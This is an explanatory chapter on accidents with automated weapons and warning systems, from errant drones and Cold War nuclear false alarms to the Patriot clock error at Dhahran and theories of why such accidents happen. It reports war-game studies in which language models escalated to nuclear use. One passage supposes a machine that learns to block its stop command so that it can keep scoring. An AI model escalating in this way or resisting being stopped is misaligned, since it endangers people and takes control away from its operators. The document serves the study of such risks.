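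In September 2009 American operators lost control of a Reaper, a large armed drone, over Afghanistan. It stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country, so the Air Force sent a fighter to shoot it down. In August 2010 a Fire Scout, a small uncrewed US Navy helicopter, lost contact with its operators in Maryland and flew about 23 miles, entering the restricted airspace around Washington, before operators regained control from another ground station. The Navy blamed a software fault that kept the helicopter from following its instructions for lost contact.

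Nobody was hurt in either case. An errant drone does no harm most of the time, so people have minutes or hours to deal with it. They would have much less time if the drone were allowed to attack on its own.

### Weapons released without a link

An enemy can jam a drone's radio link, so an armed force may let the drone complete its attack without human supervision. The force then has to rely on limits on the area the drone searches, the time it flies and the kind of target it may attack.

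Scharre shows why these limits matter by comparing two weapons that destroy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and an operator has to launch it at a known or likely radar. The Israeli Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both mistook friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long to find a wrong target. HARM's operator can also consider whether the particular radar stands among houses, while Harpy's operator can only judge whether it is acceptable to attack radars in the area generally. Each weapon destroys itself when it attacks, so it can make only one such mistake. A reusable drone carrying several missiles could repeat the mistake until it had fired them all.

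The number of wrong attacks to expect is roughly the area searched, times the number of similar-looking objects per square kilometre, times the chance of mistaking one for a target. Suppose a drone searches 100 square kilometres an hour in a region with one lorry for every 20 square kilometres, and it mistakes 2 per cent of lorries for tanks. It will meet five lorries an hour and attack one about every ten hours. Fifty drones flying for two hours each would attack about ten lorries. A supervisor with a video link could call off the remaining attacks after seeing the first mistake, but without a link nobody finds out until the drones have finished. If people start fleeing a nearby town by lorry after the launch, the estimate that made the attack look acceptable will be too low.

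#### Chasiv Yar

In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that Ukraine had tried such weapons on people two years earlier. By his account, ten quadcopters in "Terminator mode" searched an area near the eastern town of Chasiv Yar and attacked what they found, while their operators had no connection to them and no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Footage from piloted drones sent afterwards showed that the targets hit included "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

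If that description is accurate, the operators relied almost entirely on the limits on area and time. The drones' choice of target would not have protected anyone who happened to be there, including a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) attributes the claim to Kokhanovskyy and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine does not allow AI to control the last stage of an attack. The article also notes that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. Inspectors can later find bodies and a truck, but they can't tell what the software identified them as, so the test provides very little evidence of how often such drones would make mistakes.

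#### Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation in which Ukrainian officials said the drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. Their small Nvidia computers held pictures of the terrain and code that, the officials said, showed what kinds of target the drones had been trained to recognise. The officials believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where it picks its own final target, such as a propane tank.

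This is good evidence that the drones could attack without a pilot, though nearly all of it comes from one side in the war. The reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the computers, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

It is much less clear that the drone chose to attack people. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall while trying to reach the petrol station and that its debris killed the three. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, writes that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. He argues that its operators had "selected a target category, not a victim". Piloted drones hit walls too, so nobody can say whether a human pilot would have saved these people, but a pilot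 could have seen them and tried to turn away.

The technology used to attack a city's petrol station is also available to armies with better aims. The computers cost only a few hundred dollars, and Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that they are available through resale markets even though Nvidia does not sell them in Russia. Each drone can do limited damage, but at that price the number of drones could become very large.

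### What counts as losing control

These cases are a useful test of definitions of loss of control. Scharre defines it as any behaviour that departs from the operator's intention. His definition covers Tang's torpedo and the gun at Lohatla, but it also covers a drone that drifts off course for a second before its pilot corrects it. It excludes Kokhanovskyy's drones as long as they hit his intended targets, even though nobody could have stopped them.

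Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that people who write about losing control seldom explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, enough power to overcome obstacles, the ability to change goals, and subsystems with compatible goals. Whether control has been lost depends on whose goals are at stake and at what level. When O'Kane lost control of a torpedo and then of his submarine, the US Navy still had control of its campaign in the Pacific.

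Much of the recent literature defines loss of control more narrowly. Chin and colleagues quote a 2025 definition by Somani and colleagues, which concerns human oversight failing to constrain "an autonomous, general-purpose AI". That definition excludes all the weapons described here. Chin and colleagues also discuss Stix and colleagues (2025), who describe losses of control by their severity and duration. This approach works better for weapons because it distinguishes Tang's 20 fatal seconds from the Shadow's long, harmless flight.

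For a commander, the most practical question is still whether anyone can predict, limit or stop the weapon in time. A commander who launches a drone without a communications link deliberately gives up the ability to stop it. That may be reasonable if she can predict what the drone will do and has set tight limits on it, and reckless if she is guessing.

None of these failures required a machine with goals of its own. A bad gyroscope was enough to cause the one on Tang, and a broken gearbox was enough at Lohatla. Chin and colleagues likewise argue that people can lose control without an AI gaining it.

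Goals could still make a loss of control worse by lengthening t₃, the time needed to stop the system. A gearbox does not resist repair, but a T5 torpedo would keep turning towards a noisy submarine that tried to steer out of its way. The crew could escape by keeping quiet. A machine that scored more points by staying in action, like the drone in Hamilton's thought experiment, might learn to block the stop command. Then t₃ would have no obvious upper limit, and the operators might have to wait for the machine to run out of fuel or ammunition.

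## Warning systems and automated opponents that push towards an unwanted war

A false warning of nuclear attack can do far more harm than a faulty gun, because the people who believe it may command thousands of warheads. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union automated much of their missile warning so that an enemy could not destroy their weapons on the ground. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, those systems gave false warnings of attack.

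### False alarms of a nuclear attack

The American system used satellites to detect the heat of a missile's motor and ground radars to track the missile itself some minutes later. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), an American and Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado, analysed the data and sent its results to other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and of Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. If a detection looked suspicious, the duty officers conferred. They could then bring in senior commanders for a threat assessment conference and, as a last step, the president for a missile attack conference.

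In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 147 conferences in 18 months about detections that might have threatened North America, or one about every four days. Only four threat assessment conferences took place in 1979 and 1980, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. This is the most extreme form of the Patriot batteries' base-rate problem, because there were no real attacks.

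On 9 November 1979, data from a test scenario got into NORAD's live warning computers, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981), a report by Congress's auditors. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that screens displayed 1,400 approaching Soviet missiles. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that earlier false warnings had looked odd, but this one looked just like an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles. Good test scenarios are supposed to look real, which made this one dangerous when it appeared on live screens.

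According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), missile crews under the Great Plains strapped themselves into their chairs and prepared to launch. Bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the emergency command plane took off (Kimball, 2019). NORAD concluded after about eight minutes that there was no attack. Officers could check the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing, because the test data that caused the alarm had entered the system downstream of them.

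Sources disagree about which false alarm nearly reached President Carter. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* says that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was woken that night and was about to phone Carter when the warning proved false. Kimball dates the call that woke Brzezinski to June 1980. If Kimball is right, the next alarm, caused by a faulty chip, came closer to reaching the president than the senators' account suggests.

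#### The 46-cent chip

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980 the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The command post rang NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller still sent the bomber crews to start their engines so that they could take off before the missiles arrived if the attack was real. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later the Pentagon's display also showed missiles.

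Within minutes, the officers concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the data showed different attacks at different command posts, and the numbers did not change as they would in a real launch.

To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty circuit in the equipment that assembled the messages replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its officers couldn't see the false warnings. On 6 June, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warning came back, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

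The response also continued after the threat had been ruled out. On 3 June the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically set off preparations. The Pacific Command's airborne command post got ready, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming.

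Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly at each step. GAO wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements are compatible because, although nobody was about to launch a missile, bombers with their engines running and a command plane in the air are exactly what the other side's warning officers look for.

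The repairs were fairly simple. NORAD changed the format of its line checks, installed a display of its outgoing messages and moved software testing to a separate site that cost $16 million. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warnings with data straight from the sensors before alerting the bombers, at least under most conditions.

#### Petrov's five missiles

Soviet radars could give leaders perhaps 15 minutes' warning of an attack. Satellites that could detect a launch as it happened were expected to double that, and in 1983 the Soviet Union added them to its command system. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker south of Moscow where officers checked the satellites' warnings.

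Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Forden and colleagues think the satellite had detected sunlight. Its designers had pointed it at the American missile fields from a very low angle so that the atmosphere would absorb unwanted light. But close to the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight like mirrors, and the angle chosen to keep sunlight out then let in far more of it. This is the best available explanation, but it has not been proved.

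Petrov reported the alarm as false because it showed only five missiles, and he believed that the United States would start a war only with a massive strike. He had less evidence than the Americans did, because ground radars could not yet have detected missiles that had just left Montana. His reasoning was good, but if the fault had shown a massive strike, as the American test scenario did in 1979, the same reasoning would have led him to conclude that the attack was real.

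There are good reasons to doubt the popular claim that Petrov saved the world. Several levels of command above him would also have assessed the alarm, and Soviet forces were organised mainly to retaliate after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The general staff might have issued a preliminary command to ready the missiles and gone no further. Forden and colleagues are less sure, since it is unclear who could have authorised a launch at the time. Petrov didn't know what his superiors would do either, and investigators later tried to blame him for the incident.

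### The KGB's computer and its spies

The Soviet Union rushed those satellites into service because it feared that the United States might attack without warning. The KGB, the Soviet security service, measured the danger with a computer model called VRYAN, which went into service in 1979. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once top-secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes the model. It reportedly held 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, chosen from the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 people supplied it with data.

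The model gave the United States a fixed value of 100 and scored Soviet power against it. Its experts considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at a score of 60 and would have preferred 70. By 1984 the score was 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security.

The model measured relative strength, not hostile acts. Its users treated Soviet weakness as a sign of danger because they assumed that an America with decisive superiority might attack. If that assumption was wrong, a stagnant Soviet economy could lower the score to 40, even with accurate data and nobody in Washington planning a war. Like the score in Wiener's war game, this score was a proxy for something its makers could not measure.

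The KGB looked for signs of an actual attack through a separate intelligence effort, Operation RYaN, which began in 1981. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, analyses papers about the operation from the Stasi, East Germany's security service. The KGB's catalogue eventually listed 292 indicators, including some about the White House car park. The KGB had earlier told officers in London to check stock levels at blood banks. The two services do not seem to have ranked or weighted the indicators, and the papers do not show how many together they would have treated as a sign of attack.

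Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, called the operation a "vicious circle". Moscow required officers abroad to report alarming information even if they didn't believe it, then became alarmed by the reports and asked for more. An officer could accurately count the lit windows at a ministry and still add to a false picture, because Moscow hadn't asked him for signs that the West was not preparing for war.

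This circle ran inside one intelligence service, but it could become part of a larger one between the two sides. Before 1980, Soviet submarines on duty had to be able to launch within four hours. By the mid-1980s, fear of a surprise attack had led the navy to cut this to 20 minutes. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. If NATO had responded with an alert of its own, Soviet intelligence officers would have had real military preparations to report.

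The officers running Able Archer saw signs of the Soviet alert and did not respond, which stopped the cycle of each side reacting to the other. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the officers had acted correctly, but on instinct, since nobody had told them that Soviet leaders might really be afraid. American intelligence estimates in 1984 still described Soviet talk of war as propaganda.

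How much the computer contributed is uncertain. The board suspected that a precise number appealed to Soviet leaders, nearly all of whom had trained as engineers. The declassified review includes a claim, with its source blacked out, that the Soviet Union would attack within weeks if the score fell below 40. But the board found no military plans tied to the model and could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner circle. In a private talk in May 1981, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, said that the United States was preparing for war but "not willing to start a war". The last KGB chairman dismissed Operation RYaN as "a sort of window dressing". Soviet leaders' fear of an attack was probably genuine, and the warning system probably added to it but did not create it.

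### Perimeter and the pressure to fire early

A surprise attack might also kill the few people who could order a Soviet launch. The board thought that without them the arsenal would "probably sit by, helpless". A leader who expects to lose the use of his weapons this way has a strong reason to fire as soon as he gets a warning, even a doubtful one.

The Soviet system Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead or cut off, according to the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair. He described it in an American newspaper in October 1993, in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993). American intelligence had seen part of a test in November 1984, when it tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart, but it noticed nothing unusual.

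In later accounts of Dead Hand, people have a larger role. Leaders would switch the system on in a crisis. Sensors would monitor for radiation, flashes of light, ground shocks and a rise in air pressure, and the system would check whether it had lost contact with the general staff. According to The Citizen's *Dead Hand's nuclear revenge*, officers on duty still had to authorise the launch of command missiles, which would transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. The National Interest's *Dead Hand* notes widespread disagreement about how autonomous the system was and whether it still exists.

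Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet missile officer who worked on Perimeter, argued that it made war less likely. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a Wired article in which he and another Russian, Zheleznyakov, say that it was meant to keep Soviet leaders from launching too early. A leader who got a warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if he died.

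The leader weighs the same two mistakes as an air-defence operator with a doubtful alarm. Launching is better only if the chance that the warning is real exceeds W/(W + L), where L is the loss from waiting if the warning is real and W is the loss from launching if it is false.

Suppose a leader thinks that losing his whole arsenal unused would be as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake, so that L equals W. He will launch once he is more than 50 per cent sure that an attack is real. If Perimeter reduces L by nine-tenths, he will wait until he is about 91 per cent sure. Nobody knows the real values, but any reduction in L raises the threshold for launching.

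This only requires Soviet leaders to know about the system and trust it, so it could have worked while Perimeter was secret. Perimeter could not deter the United States, however, unless the United States knew about it. No leader is known to have held back in a crisis because of Perimeter, and the best-known testimony that restraint was its purpose comes from people explaining a system that others had called a doomsday machine.

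Perimeter could also start a war by accident. RAND, an American research organisation, lists a false signal from the system as one of three routes to an inadvertent nuclear conflict, along with a false early warning and the escalation of a conventional war. Using different kinds of sensors helps, since an earthquake could shake the ground and cut telephone lines but would not raise the radiation level. The officers provide less protection than it might seem, because someone in a bunker who has lost contact with his government, and whose instruments indicate nuclear explosions, has little basis for refusing to launch.

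### When two machines answer each other

During the Able Archer exercise, people could choose not to react, but they might not get that chance if two automated forces faced each other. Even if each side considered its own rule for answering attacks moderate, the two rules together could produce a battle that neither side chose.

Suppose two navies, A and B, have armed drones in the same strait. Each navy programs its drones to answer an attack with a fixed multiple of the damage it caused. A faulty drone belonging to A does 10 units of damage to B. B's drones respond with 10 units times B's multiplier, A's drones respond with that amount times A's multiplier, and so on. The numbers are invented, and the rule is similar to, but simpler than, the equations that the scientist Lewis Fry Richardson used for arms races.

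| A's multiplier | B's multiplier | Product | First four replies | Tenth reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 8, 6.4, 5.1, 4.1 | 1.1 | Dies out |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 6, 9, 5.4, 8.1 | 5.9 | Dies out slowly |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.20 | 8, 12, 9.6, 14.4 | 24.9 | Grows |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7 | 61.9 | Grows |

The exchange dies out if the product of the two multipliers is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In both the second and third rows, B always hits back more softly than it was hit, yet the fighting fades in one and grows in the other. B's engineers could test their own rule perfectly and still not know which outcome they would get, because it also depends on A's software, which A keeps secret.

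Errors of perception can also make a stable pair of rules unstable. If both multipliers are 0.9, the fighting dies out. But if each side's sensors overestimate the damage it has suffered by 25 per cent, each multiplier is in effect 0.9 × 1.25, or 1.125, and the fighting grows. Both navies would believe they were showing restraint, because each would have recorded doing less damage than it suffered.

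A minimum reply causes a different problem. If each side answers with 0.8 times the damage it took plus a fixed 3 units, to show that no attack goes unpunished, the exchange settles at 15 units a reply. It won't become a great war by itself, but the two forces will keep shooting at each other indefinitely over a fault in one drone.

NDU Press (2023), the US National Defense University's publisher, distinguishes accidental escalation, which follows from an event nobody intended, from inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act is more provocative than the actor meant it to be. The drone's first shot is accidental, while the replies are closer to inadvertent escalation because each navy decided in advance to answer attacks.

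Automation matters here mostly because it speeds up replies. With both multipliers at 1.2, the damage per reply grows tenfold in 13 replies. That gives two governments almost two weeks to telephone each other if each reply takes a day, but only 26 seconds if each takes two seconds. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* refers to fears of such "flash wars", and CNAS (2021) warns that people could lose control over both escalation and the ending of a war if combat outpaces them. CNAS also points out that competition might make handing over control seem necessary, because a navy that waits for a human decision could lose its drones to one that doesn't.

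Real forces would differ from the table in ways that could limit the escalation. They run out of drones, and commanders can cap what a machine may do unsupervised. A cap on one side limits both sides' replies. If A's drones never do more than 20 units of damage in a reply, B's replies in the last row can't exceed 24. But A would then be losing each round, and a commander under attack might be tempted to lift the cap. No war is known to have started through a loop between fully automated forces, so the evidence comes from games.

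### War games with machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a RAND Corporation report, uses a war game to study the problem. It recommends that armed forces evaluate how new systems, and new ways of using them, could escalate a conflict, and that researchers play more scenarios. In an article that discusses the game, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation explains that older theories of deterrence may not be enough because people will have to deter machines, and machines will have to deter people and each other. For example, a bluff that would frighten an admiral might have no effect on a program that has no way to represent it.

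Later studies gave the decisions to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) tested models playing invented nations. Most escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Those models are now old, but later studies took up the same question.

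Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran the most detailed of these. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing among 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described in words without numbers. Occasionally the game replaced a move with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose move was replaced knew that it was an accident.

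Each model played 14 times, counting a game against itself as two plays. The table gives the share of those plays in which the model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

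Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them. When a model de-escalated, it reduced the violence without giving anything up. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than they made the other side yield. In terms of the two-navies example, the models' multipliers were often above 1.

The last column needs care because it is based on three games. Gemini chose all-out war in one. Payne writes in the main text that GPT-5.2 reached it in the other two through the accident rule, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Some footnotes, however, describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's own choice. If the main text is right, those two games are better examples of an unwanted war. GPT-5.2 had described the expanded campaign as "strictly limited to military targets", but it had escalated so far that one random error was enough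 to cause all-out war.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger and simpler test. It gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, varying which country had to decide, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 per cent of the time, and almost all of these answers were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers, and was also the most likely to choose no escalation at all.

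That is much less escalation than Payne found, partly because Jensen and colleagues count single answers, while Payne counts whole games, some of which lasted 40 turns. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, and the turns were independent, it would do so at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. The rest of the difference is probably because a crisis worsens as each side responds to the other, which a single question leaves out.

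### How much the set-up decides

One objection is that these wars are simulated, and the researchers write the roles, the options and the conditions for winning. Payne's games all produced a winner, and Payne had described the leadership of one of the two countries as willing to take risks. A player that expects to lose everything at the final turn gains nothing by waiting.

Payne's results support this. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its plays and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features. But a model that looks passive in one scenario and ruthless in another doesn't have a fixed level of aggression that a researcher could measure once and report to a defence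 ministry.

Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards. Comparing the game with history is difficult because real leaders faced real deaths, and people playing the same game might also use nuclear weapons freely. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a game about a US-China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive. That game had no nuclear options, so its results don't show whether people would have shown more restraint in Payne's game.

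Jensen and colleagues directly tested how the set-up affects models' choices. Seven of their eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. The researchers also asked every question five times, with the answer options in random order, and the answer was the same all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. In another study they cite, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese instead of English.

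The objection is therefore right about the percentages, which are not the chance that a model would start a real war. It is less reassuring about using models as advisers, because a staff officer in a real crisis would naturally write that the country's survival was at stake and ask about a nuclear option. The model might then repeat the officer's own alarm in what looked like independent advice. Spies in Operation RYaN similarly reported Moscow's own fears back to it as if they were independent intelligence.

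Advice is also more likely to lead to harm. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but those promises don't cover the assessments and lists of options that these people read. The false report about the Chinese ship reached commanders this way. An officer who asks a model a question only once can't see whether its answer would vary. On more than half of the escalation questions in Jensen and colleagues' test, at least one of five identical requests produced a different answer.

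## How known faults reach the battlefield

Some of the faults behind these accidents had turned up in tests long before anyone died, like the misclassified tracks behind the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. The clearest case of a known fault that killed people also involved Patriot. On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97 people, and no Patriot missile was launched to stop it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Army had known about the fault for two weeks and had already corrected the software, but the corrected version didn't reach Dhahran until the day after the attack.

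### The clock at Dhahran

Patriot's radar first searches with a wide beam. When it detects something that could be a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be when the radar next scans and sets a small zone there, called the range gate. The radar then processes only what is inside the gate. If the object appears there, the system confirms it as a Scud and keeps tracking it.

To make this prediction, the computer needed the missile's speed and the time since the last detection. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains that the computer counted time in tenths of a second from startup and then converted the count into seconds. The conversion required multiplying by 0.1, which has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer had only 24-bit registers, so it cut the number short. *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, by the computer scientist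 Robert Skeel (1992), gives the stored value as 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about one part in a million.

After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the total error was

3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.343 seconds.

The table gives GAO's figures. The last column scales up a measurement from Israel, where the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
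|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The missile should be in the middle of the gate. At a shift of 50 per cent it is at the edge, and Patriot can no longer track it. The distances assume a Scud flying at about 2,000 metres per second. At 3,750 miles an hour, the lower speed GAO gives elsewhere, the last shift would be about 575 metres, still far outside the gate.

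Skeel saw that rounding alone could not explain the miss. The prediction depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are wrong by the same proportion, the error almost disappears. Take two pulses one second apart after 100 hours. If the computer cuts both times short, it calculates a gap of 0.999999 seconds. If it converts the later time accurately and cuts only the earlier one short, it calculates

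360,001 − 359,999.657 = 1.343 seconds,

and looks for the missile much too far along its path.

Skeel found that this kind of mismatch had occurred. While adapting Patriot to fast ballistic missiles for the Gulf conflict, programmers had added a more accurate routine for converting the time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. The error had done little harm while it affected every conversion, but reducing it in only some places made it dangerous. Skeel does not name his source and GAO does not mention the routine, but his account explains something that GAO's does not.

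### Why the correction came too late

Engineers had designed Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft, and expected it to move often and run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, batteries generally stayed where they were. The Army had little data on how they performed, because Patriot had no built-in recorder and American commanders refused to attach external ones, fearing they might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did attach recorders, and on 11 February the Army learned from their data about the shift after eight hours of continuous running.

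The Army released corrected software five days later, on 16 February. It took another ten days to reach Dhahran, a delay that officials attributed to the difficulty of arranging wartime transport.

A specific warning could have reached users much sooner. On 21 February the Patriot project office told them that "very long run times" could shift the gate and that new software was coming, but it did not say how long was too long. Officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail, and they had not used the Israeli data to work out when that would happen. The data showed a shift of 20 per cent in eight hours, or 2.5 per cent an hour. At that rate, the shift would reach 50 per cent, enough for the system to fail, after 20 hours. On the day of the attack, the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

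A crew that knew the limit could have restarted the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have kept the system offline for at most 18 minutes out of 100 hours. Six batteries protected the area's airfields and ports, so commanders could probably have staggered the restarts.

A correct clock might not have saved the soldiers. Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriot could hit Scuds at all. But the battery had no chance of stopping a missile it couldn't track.

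### Three explanations

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied the Three Mile Island accident, would look for the cause in the system's structure. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, the steps have no slack between them, so a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow called the result a normal accident, which is to be expected even when each part is well made. His theory predicts investigators will find that small failures combined in a way nobody foresaw.

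Theorists of high-reliability organisations study workplaces that have fewer accidents than their dangers would suggest, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They credit constant training, a preoccupation with what could go wrong and a willingness to let experienced operators make decisions in an emergency. They expect accidents where crews are inexperienced or the organisation does not learn from its mistakes.

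The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that both theories begin too late, after an armed force has received the system, and looks at how the force buys and develops software. In the traditional "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements, then a contractor designs, builds and tests the software in that order. The soldiers who will use it try it only near the end, when changes are expensive. Ding expects this to result in confusing displays, overlooked hazards that a user could have pointed out, and known hazards that go uncorrected.

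| Explanation | Where the trouble starts | What investigators should find | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Complexity and tight coupling | A combination nobody foresaw | A simpler system with more slack, or none at all |
| High reliability | The organisation using the system | Poor training or failure to learn | Practice and a stronger safety culture |
| Ding | Buying and development, often years earlier | A predictable problem left in place | Users involved from the start |

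Ding uses Dhahran to illustrate his theory. He argues that it was not a "normal accident", because specialists understood the cause and had a fix. He also argues that a better Army culture could not have prevented it, because the fault came from a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractor's programmers. There clearly was a disconnect, since the people maintaining the software did not know how long crews ran it.

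But Ding dismisses the other theories too quickly. Putting a 20-hour limit in the message of 21 February would have required no new software, only the kind of care that high-reliability theorists recommend. If Skeel is right, Perrow's theory is also relevant, because the new routine and the old code interacted in a way that nobody intended. Skeel's account complicates Ding's remedy of frequent revision, which helps only if somebody checks each revision properly. The Army modified Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and a hurried wartime change seems to have made the clock error matter.

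### Ding's cases

Accidents usually have several causes, so Ding tests his theory in two ways. He looks for evidence that only his theory predicts, such as a known hazard that did not make the system more complex and that extra training could not have removed. He also asks whether how the military bought the software led to the complexity or the badly prepared crews that rival theories use to explain accidents. He chose three accidents that people often explain with those rival theories, which makes the test harder for his own theory.

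His most striking evidence concerns the Vincennes. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, who had served on warships in the Vietnam War, was an engineer at RCA, the company developing Aegis. He wanted the Aegis display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, and recalls screaming at his boss about it. Without it, operators had to work out the change themselves during a battle by subtracting altitudes taken at different times. Jaffe also recalls that the Navy discussed the written requirements with RCA in a single meeting of a few hours. The official report on the shootdown never mentions RCA, though it mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times.

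An engineer had therefore asked for the missing feature more than ten years before the crew reported a climbing airliner as descending. But Cox's history suggests that the crew were reading the altitude of another aircraft, which had the airliner's old track number. If so, the indicator would have correctly shown that this other aircraft was descending. Ding replies that in that case the software should have alerted the crew to the change of number. That criticism is reasonable, but it concerns a different design flaw from the one Jaffe had noticed.

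The 2003 Patriot shootdowns only partly support Ding's argument. He concedes that one possible cause of the F/A-18's loss, false tracks created by radars operating close together, fits Perrow's theory better.

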